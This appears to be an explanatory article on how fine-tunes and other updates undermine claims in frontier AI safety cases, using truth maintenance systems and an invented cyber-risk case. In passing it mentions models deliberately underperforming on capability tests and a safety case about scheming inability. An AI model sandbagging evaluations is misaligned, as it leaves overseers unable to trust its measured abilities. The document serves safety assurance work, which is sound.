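# Tracking which frontier model safety claims survive a fine-tune or update

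## What a safety case claims and how a model update can undermine it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Petrochemical and transport companies adopted them over the following decades, partly in response to accidents. Safety approval in those industries had mostly meant following specific design rules, which critics said gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Whoever writes a safety case has more freedom to choose methods but a heavier burden of proof, because the system is considered unsafe until the argument persuades a reviewer otherwise.

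Since about 2024, researchers and developers have tried to apply the method to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case into four parts: the objectives (what "safe enough" means), the arguments, the evidence, and the scope (the conditions under which the case holds). The scope should list which changes the case already allows for and which require a new version. In the paper's example, the case allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and similar techniques, and for extra training with roughly a tenth of the original computing power. Beyond that, the developer has to prepare a new case.

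Engineers in older industries expect to maintain a safety case from the first design until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues criticize work on safety cases for frontier models for concentrating on the decision to deploy and neglecting the rest of the system's life. That neglect is a problem because a developer may alter a frontier model many times after deciding to deploy it.

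### Claims, evidence, assumptions and justifications

Claims are the statements that a safety case's argument has to support, and they form a hierarchy. The top claims tend to be broad and hard to prove directly, so developers break them down into narrower claims that someone can check. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and ends with claims about whether it scored above a given human baseline on a given set of hacking exercises.

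Evidence is a dated result from a particular version of the system, such as a test score or a report from red-teamers (people who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). If a model failed 90 of 100 exercises in March, that stays true however the model changes in April, but people may no longer learn much from the result about the model now in use.

An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proof and that may later be withdrawn. For example, anyone who bases a claim about real attacks on a model's failure in a set of exercises has to assume that the exercises resemble real attacks closely enough.

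A justification is a recorded list of statements that together support a claim. If any statement on the list no longer holds, the justification becomes invalid. A claim with several justifications can survive the loss of one. A claim is undermined when it loses its last valid justification. It is then unsupported, but it may still be true.

Authors can also record defeaters, which are doubts that cancel a justification if they are not rebutted. Goemans and colleagues give the example of evaluators with a commercial incentive to pick exercises the model does badly on. If they did pick exercises that way, a low score would give the safety claim very little support.

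### Two ways of drawing the argument

Most authors set out a safety case as a diagram, and two notations are common. Researchers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) is its current definition. In GSN, rectangles called goals hold claims, circles called solutions refer to evidence, and parallelograms called strategies describe how a goal follows from the goals beneath it. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Arrows join the shapes and may never form a loop, so no goal can support itself. An assumption in GSN is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" that applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it. A justification in GSN is a note explaining why the author chose a certain goal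 or strategy, which is narrower than the recorded reason defined above.

Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) has fewer parts. Adelard, the firm that developed the notation, defines a claim on its page *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. An argument describes how the claim is supported, and evidence is a reference to a document such as a reliability report. The argument box is optional where the step is obvious. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read. They add side-claims, which state what an argument step depends on, for example that a set of exercises represents real-world conditions. They support some side-claims with evidence and leave others as assumptions.

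Neither notation guarantees that an argument is sound, because a diagram only shows what its author asserts. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say it is still an open question which notation suits frontier models better. Their article, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

### Kinds of model update

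A model update is any change to the deployed system. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A developer can adjust all the weights, or use fewer computing resources with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the old weights in place and trains a small set of added ones. Further reinforcement learning also changes the weights, by rewarding the model for outputs that score well.

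Other updates leave the weights alone. A developer may rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), replace a filter, connect the model to a new tool such as a web browser, or change a setting such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. To save money, a developer may also compress the model. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, and pruning removes some weights. Distillation goes further and trains a smaller model to imitate the larger one. The biggest change is moving users to a successor model.

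Changes to the hardware and software that run a model can also affect its behavior. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, mention new graphics chips, new compiler settings and routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers. Not every update comes from a considered decision. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X encountered a version of the Grok chatbot with an altered system prompt. The company behind Grok blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third.

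The person responsible for a safety case may not hear that the model has changed. Many products run on a model that another company maintains, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out, and that company can alter the model without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by querying 189 endpoints, the addresses at which customers reach a hosted model, every hour for more than four months. They compared the probabilities returned for the first word or word fragment of the answer and found 37 likely changes, 33 of them at Fireworks, Lambda, Nebius and Chutes. The method detects any systematic shift in the outputs and cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, so some of the 37 may be harmless. In trials it could detect a single step of ordinary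 fine-tuning, but every method they compared had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. Hourly checks of one endpoint cost only about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so most of the expense lies in working out what a change means for the claims about the model.

All these updates happen at a definite moment. Developers train a model, freeze it, test it and deploy it, and a test result holds until the next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how this would change if models kept learning from their users after deployment. The weights would drift away from the tested ones, with no single point at which to test again. In January 2026, its author thought this kind of learning was still some way off in frontier models.

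### An invented case

In a small example, a developer has deployed a mid-sized model behind an output filter, a separate program that reads each answer and withholds it if it looks harmful. The developer wants to show that the model will not give serious help with a cyberattack. Under a definition borrowed from Goemans and colleagues, help is serious if it raises a person without security skills to the level of a more capable attacker. The safety case contains nine statements.

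| Label | Kind | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| T | Top claim | The model will not give serious help with a cyberattack. |
| C1 | Claim | The model lacks the ability to give such help. |
| E1 | Evidence | The model scored below the threshold in a test of hacking ability. |
| A1 | Assumption | The test drew out the model's full ability. |
| A2 | Assumption | The deployed weights are the tested weights. |
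| C2 | Claim | The output filter blocks such help. |
| E2 | Evidence | The filter blocked harmful answers in a test. |
| A3 | Assumption | The deployed filter is the tested filter. |
| A4 | Assumption | The deployed model's outputs resemble the outputs in the filter test. |

Four justifications join them:

- E1, A1 and A2 together support C1.
- E2, A3 and A4 together support C2.
- C1 alone supports T.
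- C2 alone supports T.

C1 is an inability claim, Goemans and colleagues' term for a claim that would hold even without any safeguards. C2 depends on a safeguard. Goemans and colleagues treat A1 as a claim that needs its own evidence, because a test can understate a model's ability if the testers don't try hard enough or the model underperforms on purpose. A full case would also have to defend the choice of exercises. The invented case omits that defense for brevity.

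Any test before deployment depends on A2. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes it as the condition that the model that testers examine is the same one users receive.

The either/or at the top departs from both GSN and CAE. The Safety-Critical Systems Club reads two lines of argument that lead to the same goal in core GSN as both necessary. GSN has a symbol for choice, but it is for reusable patterns, and authors normally have to settle the choice before they deliver the finished argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines a published Google DeepMind case, lists an either/or argument among that case's departures from CAE. The invented case keeps its either/or because it raises the question of whether T can still hold if C1 is lost, which a single chain of support would not raise.

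### When the developer fine-tunes the model

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations and leaves the filter unchanged. A2 becomes false as soon as the new weights are deployed. E1 still accurately records a test on the old weights, but with A2 false it no longer supports C1, so C1 is undermined. The new model may well be as poor at hacking as the old one, but nobody has shown that it is.

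On the other side, A3 still holds, but A4 is harder to judge. Fine-tuning in one domain can change a model's answers in others, and if the new model phrases or formats its answers differently, the filter may miss harmful ones it used to catch. A single change to the model has therefore removed one of the two supports for T and put the other in doubt, even though they looked independent.

So what should happen to T?

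Repeating every test after every update is the cautious approach, because nobody has to rely on stale results or judge which changes matter. The work required depends on the tests. Experiments in which people attempt tasks with the model's help are expensive and methodologically difficult, according to Goemans and colleagues. Even for automated tests, they want evaluators to go through several rounds of new prompts, tools and fine-tuning, where the risk warrants it, until further effort brings little improvement. Someone then has to review the argument again. The outside review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* took six people about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total, and its listed steps included no new tests of the model.

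A large developer could probably run the full set of tests for one or two updates a year, which is about the rate Chauvin and colleagues found at Fireworks, the company with the most frequent changes. A developer that adjusts prompts and filters every week could not run them each time. Requiring the full set would also delay updates that make a model safer, since a fix for a known weakness would have to wait for the tests like any other change. Some of the effort would be wasted, because rerunning the hacking test on the same weights adds almost no information when only the filter has changed.

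Repeating the old test on the new weights yields a fresh E1 and restores A2, but it does not restore A1. Prompts that brought out the old model's full ability may not suit the new one, so a low score could reflect a poor match between prompts and model. If a developer repeats the test without checking that the prompts still work, the new result may be weaker evidence than the old one was.

The other simple answer is to keep every claim until something goes wrong. This takes no work at first, and many small updates will leave the claims true. But the developer learns of a failure only through its consequences, which can take time to show. In 2025 infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them, though at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, as Chauvin and colleagues recount in their 2026 paper. Ordinary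 users notice worse answers and complain about them, but an attacker who finds that a model has become more helpful has good reason to keep quiet, so the first sign that T is false may be a successful attack. Goemans and colleagues record a related defeater, which is that harm from new kinds of attack may come faster than monitoring can catch it.

Meanwhile, the safety case still describes a model that is no longer in service. Safety engineers have long called such documents "shelf-ware", a term Feakins and colleagues take from a 2008 critique by the engineer Tim Kelly.

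The list of changes that Buhl and colleagues want in the scope of a case falls between these two answers. If fine-tuning is on the list, the developer knows that the case needs attention. The list alone does not show that C1 has lost its support, that C2 now depends on rechecking A4, or that whether T holds depends on C2. A careful reader can work this out in a few minutes for a case with nine statements. For a case with hundreds, the developer needs a stored record of which statements depend on which, and a procedure that follows the links whenever one breaks.

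## 1977 to 1983: storing the reasons for each belief

Artificial intelligence researchers built records of this kind in the 1970s for programs that solved problems by guessing. A program that planned a schedule or analyzed a circuit often had to choose a value before it had enough information, then work out what followed from that choice. If the results conflicted, it had to determine what to take back, which was difficult.

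A simple method, chronological backtracking, undoes the latest choice first. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) describes a database that has accepted 100 statements when the 101st reveals a contradiction. The program removes statement 100 and tries the new one again, then removes statement 99, and so on until the contradiction disappears. If statement 3 caused the contradiction, the program removes 97 harmless statements first and has to put them all back afterwards.

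In *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), Johan de Kleer uses a small puzzle to measure how much computation a program repeats. Three unknowns, x, y and z, can each be 0 or 1. For each one, the program computes the factorial of 100,000 or 100,001, depending on the value, and the factorial for y must differ from the other two. Working through the eight combinations separately takes 24 computations. Chronological backtracking takes 14, because it keeps the results of earlier choices while it varies later ones. Six would be enough, one for each value of each unknown. Backtracking does the other eight because it erases results whenever it backs up and keeps no record of what caused a conflict. For example, when x and y are both 0, their factorials conflict whatever z is, but the program still tries the other value of z.

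Both problems go away if the program records what each result depends on. Shapiro credits Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman with the idea of using these dependencies to guide the search, which they applied to circuit analysis in 1977. Jon Doyle, then at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, generalized the idea the same year. His *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* defines a truth maintenance system (TMS) as a way to record the justifications for a program's beliefs, together with procedures for updating those beliefs when something changes. A belief here is a statement that the program currently treats as true.

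Doyle put the record in a separate module. The problem-solving program draws conclusions and reports each one with its reasons, and the TMS works out which conclusions are still supported. In *Truth Maintenance*, a survey of the field's first twelve years, McAllester (1990) considers this separation more important than any particular mechanism in Doyle's program. Because of the separation, a TMS doesn't interpret the statements it stores. It can handle a statement about a hacking test as easily as one about a voltage, but it can't check whether a reason is any good.

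### IN and OUT

Doyle gave the details in a longer 1979 article, *A Truth Maintenance System*. Each statement has a node, which is either IN or OUT. The usual kind of reason, a support-list justification, consists of an in-list of nodes, an out-list of nodes, and the node they support. The justification is valid when every node on the in-list is IN and every node on the out-list is OUT. A node is IN if at least one valid justification supports it without relying on the node itself, and OUT otherwise. If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid, and the node it supports is a premise.

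OUT means that the record contains no valid reason for the statement, not that the statement is false. To record that a statement is false, the user adds a node for the opposite statement and gives it its own reasons. Both nodes can be OUT, if neither has a valid reason, or IN, if both do.

In one of Doyle's examples, a program arranging a meeting assumes it will be on Wednesday unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The node "the meeting is on Wednesday" has a justification with an empty in-list and one node on its out-list, "the meeting is not on Wednesday". At first nothing supports "the meeting is not on Wednesday", so it is OUT, the justification is valid, and the Wednesday node is IN. If someone then reports that half the group is away on Wednesdays, "the meeting is not on Wednesday" gains a justification and comes IN, and the Wednesday node goes OUT. Logicians call reasoning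 non-monotonic when an extra premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

Doyle used "assumption" only for nodes like the Wednesday one, which are IN because something else is OUT. In a safety case, the word also covers statements the author enters as given, which would be premises in Doyle's scheme. The difference affects which statements the program can later give up by itself.

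### Relabelling after a change

Doyle described the relabelling procedure only informally. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-Based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, wrote it out as pseudocode and added a routine for deleting a justification. For each IN node, the program stores one valid justification as the node's current support. For each OUT node, it stores a node that blocks each of its justifications. These notes show how far a change can spread. In outline, the procedure runs as follows:

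1. Record the new or deleted justification and check whether it matters. Nothing changes if a node that is already IN gains another justification, or if a node loses a justification that was not its current support.
2. Otherwise, collect the node and every node whose label depends on it, directly or through others, and clear all their labels.
3. Look for support for each cleared node, using only the labels that are already settled. Mark the node IN if it has a valid justification and OUT if something blocks every one of them. Each settled label may settle others, so pass the result on to the nodes that depend on it.
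4. If some nodes are still blank because they depend on one another, treat the undecided ones as OUT and see whether the rest fits. Back up and try again if it doesn't.

The program clears the labels before looking for support because old labels could otherwise support each other. Suppose a developer records "the new model is no better at hacking than the old one" as a reason for "no new test is necessary", and a colleague records the reverse. An expert's review also supports the statement about hacking. If the developer later withdraws the review, each statement still has a valid justification as long as the other is IN. A program that checked only validity would therefore leave both IN, even though nothing else supports them. Once the program has cleared both labels, neither statement can come IN until the other does, so both end up OUT.

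Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, made the requirement exact. Every IN node must end a finite sequence of recorded justifications and nodes. Each node in the sequence must come after a justification for it and after every node on that justification's in-list, and every node on that justification's out-list must be OUT. Doyle's rule is looser than GSN's ban on loops because it lets statements support one another if at least one of them also has support from outside the loop.

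### Tracing a contradiction to its source

Because a TMS attaches no meaning to its nodes, the user has to mark the ones that represent contradictions. Suppose the program in the meeting example also assumes that the meeting will be in the large room unless there is a reason to use another. Another group then turns out to have the large room every Wednesday. The problem-solving program adds a contradiction node that rests on three statements: the meeting is on Wednesday, it is in the large room, and the room is unavailable on Wednesdays.

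When the contradiction comes IN, a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking starts. It follows the current supports backwards from the contradiction and collects the assumptions behind it, which here are the day and the room. It sets aside any that depend on other assumptions, picks one of the rest, and supplies a justification for a node on that assumption's out-list. If it picks the room, it justifies "the meeting is in another room" by the statements that the meeting is on Wednesday and that the large room is unavailable then. The large-room assumption then goes OUT, and so does the contradiction. The program doesn't have to undo any other choices it made in the meantime.

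The new justification also lets the program reverse the decision later. If the meeting moves to Thursday, "the meeting is on Wednesday" goes OUT, the reason for using another room is no longer valid, and the large room comes back IN. Doyle called this reasoned retraction. The program drops an assumption for a recorded reason and restores it when that reason no longer holds. If the program had deleted the assumption instead, someone would have had to notice that it was worth restoring.

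Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, stresses that backtracking defeats only assumptions. It never removes a premise, so a contradiction that rests on premises alone stays IN. According to Doyle, many descriptions wrongly present the system as a program that keeps beliefs consistent. The system keeps beliefs in line with the recorded reasons, which may conflict. By 1983 Doyle was already using "reason maintenance system" as a "less deceptive" name.

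The method efficiently finds the assumptions that could be wrong but offers little help in choosing between them. Shapiro regards that choice as much less clear than the search, and mentions a system that shows the user all the candidates and lets them decide. A safety case needs the same arrangement. If an attacker does get serious help from a model, the developer should investigate before deciding whether the filter test or the ability test was wrong, because a program that picks whichever assumption is easiest to drop could leave the faulty one in place.

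### The invented case as a network

The nine statements of the invented cyber case fit this scheme directly. The evidence and the assumptions are premises. Each of the four justifications has its listed statements as its in-list and an empty out-list. All nine nodes start IN. Suppose the current support of the top claim T is the justification from C1 (the inability claim), not the one from C2 (the filter claim).

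The developer fine-tunes the model and withdraws A2, the assumption that the deployed weights are the tested ones. The program deletes the justification that made A2 a premise and clears the labels of A2, C1 and T. It then works out each label again in that order.

| Node | Before | After | What the program finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | IN | OUT | It has no justification left. |
| C1 | IN | OUT | Its only justification needs A2. |
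| T | IN, supported by C1 | IN, supported by C2 | The justification from C1 is no longer valid, but the one from C2 still is. |

The other six nodes keep their labels, and the program does not need to examine their justifications. The same would have been true of T if its current support had been C2 from the start.

T stays IN because the record has no link between the weights and A4, the assumption about the model's outputs that fine-tuning put in doubt. The TMS follows only the dependencies the developer entered, so T's label is only as reliable as the decision to enter A4 as an independent premise.

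In this version, somebody also has to remember to withdraw A2. An out-list removes that need. The developer adds a node U, "the weights have changed since the test", and replaces C1's justification with one that has E1 and A1 on its in-list and U on its out-list. As long as nothing supports U, it is OUT and C1 is IN. The developer also sets up the release software to compare a digital fingerprint of the deployed weights with one of the tested weights, and to add a justification for U if they differ. When the fine-tuned model goes into service, U comes IN and C1 goes OUT automatically.

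C1 can also come back IN without a new test. If the developer returns to the old weights, the fingerprints match again and the software withdraws the justification for U. Restoring C1 is correct because E1 came from those same weights. But if the developer had recorded an entry in the update log as the reason for U, that entry would still be there after the return to the old weights, and C1 would wrongly stay OUT.

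A more cautious developer could also put U on the out-list of the justification for A4. A single update would then remove both C1 and C2, and T would go OUT until someone rechecked the filter. This requires more work after each update, but it reflects the doubt about A4 much better than leaving A4 as a premise.

An out-list entry has a drawback that matters more in a safety case than in a meeting schedule. U is OUT when the software has compared the weights and found no difference, but also when nobody has compared them. For a company that builds on another company's hosted model, C1 could then stay IN simply because nobody has checked. The developer can require evidence of a match instead by keeping A2 on the in-list and supporting it with a dated check that expires after, say, a day. C1 then lapses if the check fails or isn't done. An outsider who can't inspect the weights would have to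 check the model's outputs, and a match there is weaker evidence than a match between weights.

Deleting a reason to withdraw it also leaves no trace. Beck notes that Doyle's procedure had no explicit step for deletion. A user could get the same effect by giving each justification an extra out-list node, meaning "this justification no longer applies", and bringing that node IN to withdraw the justification. Beck considers this a poor solution because each reinstatement requires a new copy of the justification, so the record keeps growing. For a safety case, the longer record may be worthwhile, since a reviewer could see what the developer had relied on in March and when that changed.

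### Loops through out-lists

Out-lists also allow a record with no stable labelling. Suppose a developer enters two rules: an update is in service unless the safety test is out of date, and the test is out of date if the update is in service. If the update node is IN, the test is out of date, and the update loses its justification. If the update node is OUT, the test is current, and the update has a valid justification. Beck shows that Doyle's procedure can run forever on a network of this shape. The mistake is in the record, which uses the same nodes for the situation before and after the release. Separate nodes for each version of the model would remove the loop.

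Other loops permit more than one labelling. A developer might take a low test score as a sign of weak ability unless the model underperformed on purpose, while a colleague takes it as a sign of deliberate underperformance unless the model's ability is weak. Either explanation can be IN with the other OUT without breaking any rule. The program produces only one of these labellings. Doyle wanted it to produce the one that changes the fewest labels, but that was hard to compute quickly, so the program only approximated it. Two developers who entered the same justifications in a different order could therefore end up with different safety claims, without any warning.

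In 1983 Doyle knew that a computer could check a finished labelling quickly, but not whether it could find one quickly. Charles Elkan settled the question in 1990. According to *A Hierarchy of Tractable Subsets for Computing Stable Models* (Ben-Eliyahu, 1996), Elkan showed that finding an acceptable labelling is the same task as finding a "stable model" of a logic program, a list of if-then rules that may include the word "not". Researchers have since used logic programs of this kind on safety arguments too. Finding an acceptable labelling is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Beck adds that even when the program already has an acceptable labelling and the user adds just one justification, deciding whether an acceptable labelling still exists is, in the worst case, as hard as starting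 from scratch.

A safety case should rarely hit the worst case. If no loop passes through an out-list, there is exactly one acceptable labelling, and Ben-Eliyahu notes that a program can find it in time proportional to the size of the record. Neither version of the cyber case contains any loops. Where loops do occur, the number of labellings to consider is at most two to the power of the number of nodes that appear on out-lists, which is 1,024 for ten nodes and over a trillion for 40. According to McAllester, most practical truth maintenance systems avoided the problem by having no out-lists. A safety record can keep out-lists, so that claims lapse automatically, and avoid the problem by rejecting any new justification that would close a loop through one.

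### One set of assumptions at a time

Even a record without loops can describe only one situation at a time, because each node is labelled either IN or OUT. Suppose the developer of the cyber case is choosing between two updates, a fine-tuned model and a cheaper filter, and wants to know which claims would survive each. The developer has to enter the fine-tuning, relabel the network, write down the results, reverse the change, and repeat the process for the filter. De Kleer objects that Doyle's system makes even this awkward, because it has no efficient way to switch between sets of assumptions and no way to return to an earlier state. Users could save a snapshot of every label and restore it later, but conclusions reached under one snapshot did not carry over easily to another. Later programs made switching faster. McAllester describes one method that keeps the premises in a stack, with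 those most likely to change on top, so that the program can replace a few without relabelling everything.

Faster switching still doesn't show how many assumptions can fail before T goes OUT, which a reviewer would probably ask first. After the fine-tuning, T is IN and its stored support is C2. Neither label shows that T would also go OUT if A3 failed. To find out, someone has to withdraw A3 and check T, then do the same for every other assumption, and for pairs of assumptions in a case with more lines of support. De Kleer's remedy was to store each belief with the sets of assumptions that are enough to support it.

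## 1986 to 1991: labelling each belief with the assumptions it rests on

De Kleer, who worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, came to this idea by writing programs that look for faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that every component works and predicts how the circuit should behave. If a prediction conflicts with a measurement, at least one of the components behind the prediction is faulty. To find out which, the program has to keep conflicting predictions side by side and record which components each one relies on. Doyle's system was a poor fit because it can describe only one situation at a time.

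De Kleer also thought that Doyle's system gave up too much when it dropped an assumption to resolve a contradiction. A conflict between two assumptions rules out only the conclusions that need both. Suppose one laboratory's test suggests that a model can write working attack code, and another's suggests that it can't. The developer can't rely on both results, but still needs to know what would follow from each.

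### Environments, labels and nogoods

De Kleer's program is called an assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS). Like Doyle's, it receives justifications from a separate problem-solving program, but in the basic version they have no out-lists. De Kleer defines five terms:

- An assumption is a decision to treat a statement as true. De Kleer keeps the decision separate from the statement, which may also have other reasons behind it.
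- An environment is a set of assumptions. A statement holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications.
- A nogood is an environment from which a contradiction follows.
- A context is a consistent environment together with everything that follows from it.
- A label is the list of environments that the program stores with a statement.

The program keeps every label consistent, sound, complete and minimal. A label is consistent if none of its environments is a nogood, and sound if the statement follows from each of them. It is complete if every consistent environment in which the statement holds contains an environment from the label. It is minimal if no environment in the label contains another, so that no environment includes an assumption it doesn't need.

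A premise holds whatever the assumptions, so its label is {{}}, which contains one environment, the empty set. A statement with no support has the label {}, which contains no environments.

When the problem-solving program adds a justification, the ATMS works out the new label in four steps:

1. Pick one environment from the label of each statement on the justification's list, and merge them into one set. Do this for every possible combination.
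2. Add the environments that the supported statement already had.
3. Delete any environment that contains a nogood, and any that contains another environment on the list.
4. If the label has changed, repeat the process for the statements that depend on it. If the supported statement is a contradiction, record its environments as nogoods instead, and delete them and all larger sets that contain them from every other label.

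In one of de Kleer's examples, the statements "x + y = 1" and "x = 1" support "y = 0". The label of "x + y = 1" is {{A, B}, {B, C, D}}, the label of "x = 1" is {{A, C}, {D, E}}, and {A, B, E} is a nogood. Merging each environment in the first label with each in the second gives four sets: {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. The program deletes {A, B, C, D} because it contains {A, B, C}, and {A, B, D, E} because it contains the nogood. The label of "y = 0" is therefore {{A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}}.

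*ATMS*, a set of lecture slides by Wotawa, illustrates nogoods with a coffee machine. The machine makes coffee if it has water and beans and someone has asked for a cup. If no coffee comes out, the three assumptions can't all be true, so {water, beans, request} is a nogood. If someone then checks the tank and finds water, water becomes a premise and the nogood shrinks to {beans, request}. The machine must lack beans or a request.

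This procedure can handle loops. If two statements support only each other, both have empty labels. If one of them gains an environment from elsewhere, the program passes it to the other and back, then stops because nothing has changed. The order in which the user enters the justifications doesn't affect the final labels, as it could in Doyle's system. This is partly because the ATMS has no out-lists, though de Kleer extended it in a companion paper to handle default assumptions.

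### Asking what holds after a change

To find out whether a statement holds under a given set of assumptions, the program checks whether that set contains any environment in the statement's label, without relabelling anything. De Kleer's program stored each environment as a row of bits, one for each assumption, so it could make the comparison in a couple of fast operations.

When a program moves to a new context, it has to work out which of its earlier beliefs it can keep. De Kleer called this another instance of the frame problem, the general problem of determining what a change leaves unaffected. Doyle's system has to relabel the network to find out, while the ATMS uses the subset test, under which a conclusion carries over whenever the new context still contains one of its environments.

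The test covers only conclusions that the program has already drawn. De Kleer points out that a new context starts partly empty, because rules that produced nothing in the old context may produce conclusions in the new one. Similarly, a fine-tuned model could pose a danger that the old model did not. The labels would show which old claims still had support, but they would not cover the new danger until the developer added it to the record.

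### The invented case with labels

In the invented cyber case, the developer enters the test results E1 and E2 as premises and A1 to A4 as assumptions. A premise adds nothing when the program merges environments, so the test results don't appear in any other label.

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| C1: the model lacks the ability | {{A1, A2}} |
| C2: the filter blocks such help | {{A3, A4}} |
| T: the model will not give serious help | {{A1, A2}, {A3, A4}} |

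Fine-tuning makes A2 false, because the deployed weights are no longer the tested weights. The developer therefore asks whether T holds under the remaining assumptions, {A1, A3, A4}. That set contains {A3, A4}, so T still holds. To see what a cheaper filter would do, the developer leaves out A3 and keeps A2. Neither question changes the record, so asking one doesn't affect the answer to the other.

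The reviewer can also use the label to work out how many assumptions can fail before T loses its support. T loses its support only if each of its environments loses at least one assumption. A single failure is therefore not enough, but T would lose its support if A1 or A2 failed along with A3 or A4.

Suppose the developer looks up why the team accepted A4, the assumption that the deployed model's outputs resemble those in the filter test. Before the fine-tuning, engineers had compared a sample of the model's answers with the outputs in the filter test and found them similar. The model had the same weights then as in the hacking test, so the finding applies to the deployed model only if those weights are still in use, which is assumption A2.

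The developer enters the comparison as a premise, E3, and makes A4 a claim supported by E3 and A2 together. The label of A4 is now {{A2}}, that of C2 becomes {{A2, A3}}, and that of T becomes {{A1, A2}, {A2, A3}}. After the fine-tuning only A1 and A3 remain, and T is undermined because {A1, A3} contains neither environment in T's label.

| Planned update | What becomes false | T if A4 is an assumption | T if A4 depends on A2 |
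|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | A2 | Holds through {A3, A4} | Undermined |
| Cheaper filter | A3 | Holds through {A1, A2} | Holds through {A1, A2} |
| Both | A2 and A3 | Undermined | Undermined |

The model, the filter and the tests are the same in both records. The developer has only recorded one more fact about where A4 came from, but that fact reverses the answer for the fine-tuned model. The two lines of support for T were never independent. A2 now appears in every environment of T's label, so the record shows A2 as a single point of failure.

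The developer has to withdraw the decision to assume A4 as well as add the new justification for A4, and the first step is easy to miss. In de Kleer's program, an assumption can have justifications, but it keeps its own environment when it gains one. If A4 remained an assumption, its label would be {{A4}, {A2}}. T would keep the environment {A3, A4}, and the fine-tuning would still appear harmless.

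So the program's answer depends on how finely the developer records the assumptions. An entry like A4 omits whatever it depends on, which makes a claim look better supported than it is. Coarse entries can also make a claim look worse supported than it is. If the engineers had made their comparison on a later version of the weights than the one used in the hacking test, a single assumption that "the deployed weights are the tested weights" would cover both results. A developer who deployed the later version would have to withdraw that assumption and lose both results, even though the comparison still applied. Recording which version each result came from avoids this mistake.

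De Kleer concedes that the designer of a problem-solving program can find it difficult to decide which assumptions to create. A safety case has no equivalent of a circuit's parts list to start from, so whoever writes it has to ask why anyone believed each assumption and what else would have to stay the same.

### After an incident

The choice of assumptions also affects what a developer can learn from a failure. If an attacker gets serious help from the deployed model, T is false, so every environment from which T follows becomes a nogood.

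If A4 is an assumption, the nogoods are {A1, A2} and {A3, A4}. At least one member of each pair must be false, so the developer has two separate failures to find. If A4 depends on A2, the nogoods are {A1, A2} and {A2, A3}. A failure of A2 alone would then explain the incident, so the developer should first check whether the right weights are in service. Unlike Doyle's backtracking, the ATMS doesn't select an assumption to reject.

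This reasoning assumes that the test results and the justifications are correct, but either could be wrong. A grader may have mismarked the hacking test, or a reviewer may decide that E1, A1 and A2 don't establish C1 after all. De Kleer recommends that any justification that might need to be withdrawn include an extra assumption, in effect "this step is sound". The user can then retract the step by contradicting that assumption. Deleting the justification is possible but slow, because the program has to recompute every label downstream. If the deleted step had helped to produce a nogood, any label in the record might need to change.

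A developer could treat a test result the same way, by entering "the hacking test was graded correctly" as an assumption. With each added assumption, the record shows more of what the claims depend on, but the labels get longer.

### The cost of complete labels

A record with n assumptions has 2ⁿ possible environments, because each assumption can be in or out of a set. The four assumptions of the invented case allow 16, and 100 assumptions would allow about 10³⁰. De Kleer still considered the ATMS practical with as many as 1,000 assumptions. The program stores only the smallest environments that support each statement, rather than listing them all, and a small nogood rules out every larger set that contains it. De Kleer thought it takes some ingenuity to construct a problem where this approach fails to keep the number of environments manageable.

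Provan (1988) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems*. One example is parity, which is whether an odd or even number of switches is on. For n switches, 4n + 1 simple rules are enough to work it out, but the label of "an odd number is on" needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ environments. Each environment has to mention every switch, because flipping any switch changes the answer. With 20 switches, 81 rules produce a label of 524,288 environments. A justification-based system like Doyle's, without out-lists, can work out the parity for one setting of the switches in time proportional to n.

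De Kleer knew about the parity problem and regarded it as a special case. Provan replied that almost all problems are about as bad. "Almost all" here means that if every possible logical function of n variables counts equally, the share of exceptions shrinks to zero as n grows. Most of those functions have no pattern a person would recognize, but people write safety arguments for other people to follow. Provan's theorem therefore rules out any guarantee that labels will stay short, but it is weak evidence about the labels of a typical safety case.

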